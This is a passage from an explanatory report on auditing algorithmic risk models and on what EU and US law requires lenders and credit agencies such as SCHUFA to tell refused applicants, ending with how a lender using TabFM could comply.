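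The city's documents would not have given residents reason to expect this result before the pilot ended, either. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city said that it had analysed the algorithm for bias, and it listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages. The city discovered the result because it kept checking the decisions after it began using the model, which it could have done with any kind of model.

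### How each fault came to light

| Fault | Model | Evidence that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy far below the supplier's figures | Epic, first version | Scores and outcomes |
| Predictions that followed doctors' suspicions | Epic, first version | Scores and the times of tests |
| Unequal errors between groups | COMPAS, Smart Check | Scores and outcomes |
| Age effect that contradicted the documentation | COMPAS | Scores and documents |
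| Higher scores for poor Dutch, other facts being equal | Rotterdam | Running the model on altered cases |
| Too few young people to learn from | Rotterdam | Training data |
| A bias test that nobody ran | Rotterdam | Code, handbook and the city's answer |

Outcomes revealed the faults that most kept the models from serving their purpose. Researchers can check outcomes whatever the type of model. The Michigan researchers' method worked on Epic's regression model, other researchers used much the same method on Epic's boosted-tree model, and a bank could use it on TabFM.

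The faults that required inside access were mostly in the data and in how people had handled the model. The test of Dutch skills in Rotterdam needed only black-box access, but the reporters had to get the file because the city offered no other way to score invented people. They could not have established the shortage of young people in the data from scores alone. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that the value of access depends on the question.

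Nobody found any of the faults in the table by reading a model's calculation from start to finish. This is only weak evidence against readable models, since three of the four models were secret or too complex to read. In the COMPAS dispute, a published formula would have saved several teams years of argument. It would also have helped Rodríguez, whose question was about one score rather than averages.

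### The models that nobody examined

These cases are not a representative sample of models in use. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The Michigan researchers already had their hospital's data. Of the dozens of cities Lighthouse Reports asked, only Rotterdam gave the access it requested. A private lender has no duty to answer a records request, and its customers do not have its other borrowers' records.

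The known cases may be worse than average, because journalists look for systems that they suspect of doing harm. But they may be better, because owners with something to hide have more reason to refuse access. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias, so even the agency could not say how its model compared with others. It would be a mistake to infer from four faulty models that most models are faulty, or from a lack of reports about a model that it works well.

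A legal duty to audit could cover systems whose owners would never volunteer them for auditing. Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from screening staff with AI unless they conduct bias audits. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the law works, because an employer that has published no audit may be breaking the law or may not use such software at all.

New systems are still being introduced with claims that outsiders cannot check. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) describes a pilot due to start in men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Prisoners' ratings help determine how freely they can move and which classes they can attend. Officials expect the new system, developed with the non-profit Recidiviz, to make predictions of violence about 30% more accurate, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated this.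 It could mean that the system makes 30% fewer mistakes, or that it predicts 30% more violent incidents, with any number of false alarms.

To check the claim, an investigator would need the old and new ratings for the same prisoners and a record of who later became violent. Even with these records, the ratings would be hard to judge, because prisoners with high ratings live under closer supervision, which may prevent the predicted violence. An accurate rating would then look like a false alarm, much as intensive care made asthma look harmless in the pneumonia data.

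## Legal cases: what affected people have been able to obtain

Someone who is refused a loan can rarely inspect the model herself, but she may have a legal right to an account of her own case. In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

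Lawyers long disagreed about how much this covers. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) links the dispute to the law's wording, which mentions a right to an explanation only in its introductory recitals, not in its articles. Two rulings on credit scores by the EU's highest court have settled part of the question.

### Who has to explain a credit score

Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency instead of calculating one. SCHUFA, a German agency, holds data on about 68 million people. In 2018 it sent a bank a score of 85.96% for a woman who had applied for a 5,000-euro loan, and the bank refused her. If the score is her chance of repaying, her risk of default was about 14%, close to the 13% in the loan example. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA had no payment problems on record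 for her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) reports that when OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation, the company told her the score and outlined in broad terms how it calculates scores. Citing trade secrecy, it would not say which facts it had used or how much weight it gave each. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

This left her with nobody to ask for an explanation. Whoever makes an automated decision has the duty to explain it. SCHUFA said it had made no such decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

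The Court closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The ruling also means that such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

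Some agencies continued to deny making automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes an Austrian agency that did so until a court ruled against it.

The applicant in the loan example would direct her request to the lender, because it runs its own model. If the lender automatically refuses everyone with a risk above 10%, the GDPR clearly applies. If a loan officer weighs each case, the lender can argue that the law's condition is not met because the decision is not "based solely on automated processing". This argument may fail if the officer nearly always follows the score. The bank in the SCHUFA case said that the score was only one of many factors, but the German court still found its reliance on the score sufficient.

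### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information indicated that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

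In October 2019 an Austrian court decided that the agency had broken the law. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, nevertheless declined to act, although the agency had told CK nothing new. She sued again, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list, applied to the loan formula, would look like this:

| Item on the expert's list | In the loan example |
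|---|---|
| The personal data used | Two missed payments, income of 30,000 |
| The mathematical formula | −2 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.5 × income in tens of thousands |
| The value given to her for each factor | +1.6 and −1.5 |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | None, because every change in income changes the sum |
| Scores from the same rule over the six months before and after hers | A list of other applicants' results |

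The last item would let CK check whether the agency had told her the truth. If the formula she received did not reproduce the other scores, it was not the one the agency had used.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation, but it did not adopt this list. The agency has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The Court added that a company has a duty to explain even when the calculation is complicated.

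The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But she must also be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how it used them. A statement about income alone would therefore probably not be enough for the loan applicant. A better letter might read:

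> We used your income of 30,000 and your two missed payments to estimate your risk of default at 13%, which is above our limit of 10%. We would have accepted you if you had one fewer missed payment or about 5,940 more in income.

The lender can work this out from the loan formula in a minute. The letter is much easier to understand than the formula, so even a lender with a readable model has to write an explanation.

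The words "actually applied" could be a problem for lenders with opaque models. A letter based on an approximation such as LIME could be clear but cite factors that did not affect the model's output. Neither ruling concerned such a method, and courts may accept a good approximation. In CK's case, the Court said the agency had to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable result it had reported to her.

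The court in Vienna had also asked whether she must receive enough information to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice replied that she can check her personal data through her general right of access, but it did not give her a separate right to test the company's account of the calculation. She is entitled to a true explanation, but she may need a regulator or a judge to check that it is true.

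### Trade secrets in court

Both agencies had cited secrecy as a reason to stop answering. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because a country cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance.

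Within two weeks of the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority told the financial industry in a circular that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that the explanation must address the individual's own case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It warned that it would apply the ruling immediately and could fine companies that failed to comply.

The SCHUFA case shows that a court can require a company to explain a score while letting it keep part of its method secret. In late 2025 the court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had told the woman too little. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA may keep its formula and statistical comparison groups secret, but must rank the facts about her by their influence on the score and explain how changes to them would alter it. It must also say whether data about her neighbourhood affected the score, and why a score of 85.96% counted as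 a high risk. SCHUFA had already announced a new score with published rules, so the judges saw no good reason to keep explanations of the old one secret.

By then, more than seven years had passed since the bank refused her. According to IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), this judgment required the regional data protection authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority choose how, so even then she did not get the explanation directly from the court. The court also allowed appeals.

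Other courts have been more cautious. One German court ordered a credit agency to explain how much each input contributed to a score. Another dismissed a similar claim because it found no automated decision and accepted the agency's argument for secrecy.

PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that in June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned an order to disclose the general economic statistics behind a man's credit score. The judges held that his score is personal data, but that a statistic that may be the same for many people does not become his personal data just because an agency used it to calculate his score. They did not decide whether he could get the same figures through his right to an explanation, so the legal provision an applicant chooses can affect what she receives.

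### The rules in December 2026

A loan applicant's rights now depend on several laws:

| Law | Who must answer | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | An explanation of the credit assessment, and a human review |
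| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The specific main reasons for the refusal |

EU countries had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive, the newest of the European rules, through their own laws from 20 November 2026. It covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the logic and risks of the processing and how it affected the decision. They can also give their view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

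Article 86 of the AI Act may add little for her, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers the subject. But it might still apply to any of the "main elements of the decision" that the directive does not cover.

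Under the 2024 text, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission has proposed postponing the chapter that classes systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it protects only people affected by high-risk systems, so the postponement could delay this right in practice too.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. But under the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the reason can be as short as "missed payments".

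The commentary also suggests that the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and naming the factors on which she did worst. The choice of comparison can change which reasons the letter gives. Suppose people who only just pass typically have one missed payment and an income of 20,000. Compared with them, the applicant did worse only on missed payments. If the average for all applicants is one missed payment and an income of 40,000, her income becomes a reason too. The lender could honestly send either letter. The same problem arises in choosing reference values for Shapley values.

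In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving applicants specific and accurate reasons. It withdrew this guidance in May 2025. The law and Regulation B remained in force, so lenders still owe applicants reasons, but applicants can no longer cite a current statement by the bureau that complexity is no defence.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader AI law that would have required companies to give the main reasons for an adverse decision and let people correct wrong data and appeal. The state has since re-enacted it in a new form as SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Applicants refused before then cannot rely on the new law, and lenders preparing for it need to follow its text rather than the 2024 version.

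### What people receive in practice

SCHUFA's new score, launched in March 2026, is a rare case of a large credit agency switching to a readable model. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that people can see the criteria and calculate their own result. The new score adds up points for 12 factors, down from more than 250 possible factors in the old system.

Complaints continued after the change. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that people brought to its advice centres between March and May 2026. Some could not find out why their rating had fallen although their finances had not changed. One man with over 300,000 euros available and no debts felt that his score of 695 was unfair. Another person wrote to SCHUFA in early April and had received no reply a month later. A third wanted to correct the record of how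 long he had lived at his address, but learned that he would first have to pay for an official certificate.

The federation chose especially striking cases and says they do not show how common such problems are. But they illustrate that people can object to a model even when they can see its rules, since several knew exactly which criteria had lost them points and thought those criteria unfair. A 22-year-old objected to losing points for circumstances that come with being young, such as a short history of contracts and addresses. Another person asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" To answer that question, SCHUFA would have to go beyond listing points and show that people who move often are more likely to default, and explain why it is fair to count this against someone who pays on time.

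The published score may also differ from the one a lender used. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* says that about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores had adopted the new one, and that SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. A refused applicant could therefore calculate her new score correctly without learning why her bank turned her down.

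*SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their credit score. The American approach has an advantage because a refused applicant receives either the reasons or a notice that she can ask for them. Under the GDPR's right of access, she has to know that she can ask and whom to ask.

State and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods met lawyers' expectations. They showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants who got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help a person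 exercise her rights, for example by contesting the decision.

This is a small study of selected experts, designed before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The experts might now be more favourable towards explanations based on changing the applicant's data, since the Court has suggested something similar. Their complaint that the explanations were hard to understand would still matter, because the Court requires explanations that ordinary people can follow. If legal experts struggle with a chart of SHAP values, a lender should not expect the chart alone to satisfy a refused applicant.

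### What a refused applicant should be told

Lawyers and courts have proposed three kinds of answer: how the model works, what change would have reversed the result, and why the decision was justified.

The case for disclosing **the model's workings** is that applicants cannot otherwise check the company's explanation. CK had good reason to want this disclosure, because what the agency told her contradicted the refusal. But most people cannot use a formula, and companies want to keep theirs secret. SCHUFA's decision to publish its new scoring rules weakens the case for secrecy, at least for simple scorecards. Publishing the weights of a network like TabFM would not help an applicant.

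**A change that would have reversed the result** is easier to understand and reveals less about the model. It can also expose discrimination. Górski gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have accepted her if she were 50 or younger, which she could use as evidence in court. But the lender chooses which change to mention, and could truthfully tell her instead that a higher income would have been enough. She would then have no reason to suspect that her age had counted against her. Requiring lenders to report any protected characteristic that, if different, would have changed the result would address this, but not if the model used a stand-in such as postcode.

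Górski thinks applicants need a justification of the decision as well as a technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and what reasons support it. A judge may reach a verdict by intuition but has to defend it in law in the written judgment. Górski argues that a lender should likewise give legal reasons for a refusal, because technical explanations often formally comply with the law but give consumers no information they can use.

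The complaints about SCHUFA support him, since people who knew the criteria still wanted to know why those criteria were fair. The Consumer Credit Directive also provides a standard for judging the reasons. A lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. An applicant who learns that her district lowered her score could ask how using it meets that test.

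A lender can write a respectable justification for a decision it made on other grounds. If the model refused the applicant because of her district, the lender could still cite her two missed payments, which would be good reasons for caution but not the reasons for the refusal. A justification therefore cannot replace an account of what the model did, and Górski does not propose that it should. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires that account, and his proposal would add reasons that the applicant can dispute.

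### Could a lender using one command comply?

Suppose the lender uses TabFM through BigQuery's AI.PREDICT function, which returns a probability but no explanation. The lender could still meet several of these demands if it planned for them before refusing anyone.

An organization that uses a prediction service to decide on an application can easily list the facts about the applicant that it sent to the service. It can also add altered copies of her application to the query to look for a change that would have reversed the result. It should do this when it makes the decision, because the same query may no longer reproduce the refusal by the time she complains.

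American-style reasons need only a few more rows. For each column, the lender could replace the applicant's entry with a typical one and see how far her predicted risk falls. The columns with the largest falls would be the main reasons. This method is approximate because it ignores combinations of facts. Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific, but now that the regulator's guidance has been withdrawn, it is less clear how much error a lender can accept in them.

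Describing the procedure that the service actually applied is harder. The lender can say that a general network compared the applicant with past borrowers, but this is true of everyone it scores, and the Austrian authority has said that a general description will probably not be enough. The lender cannot say which past loans counted most, because the function does not report them. If it did, a list of those loans would reveal other people's finances, so under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling the lender would have to submit it to the authority or a court first.

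The lender also has neither the weights nor the details of the sampling, so a regulator could not get them from the lender to check the explanation. In the SCHUFA case, the bank similarly had no access to the agency's calculation. But SCHUFA produced its own scores from its own records, whereas Google would probably count as a processor handling data on the lender's behalf, in which case the duty to explain would stay with the lender. The GDPR lets the regulator demand information from processors as well, so it could ask Google directly. The applicant has no such power. A careful lender would secure Google's cooperation in its contract.

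A justification depends least on the service. The lender could fit a readable model to the same past loans and give it to the officer who reviews disputed refusals. If that model also puts the applicant's risk above 10%, the officer can defend the refusal with reasons the applicant can check, as long as the letter attributes them to the officer, not the network. If the readable model puts her risk at 10% or lower, the officer has only the network's number to support the refusal and should look at her application again before confirming it.
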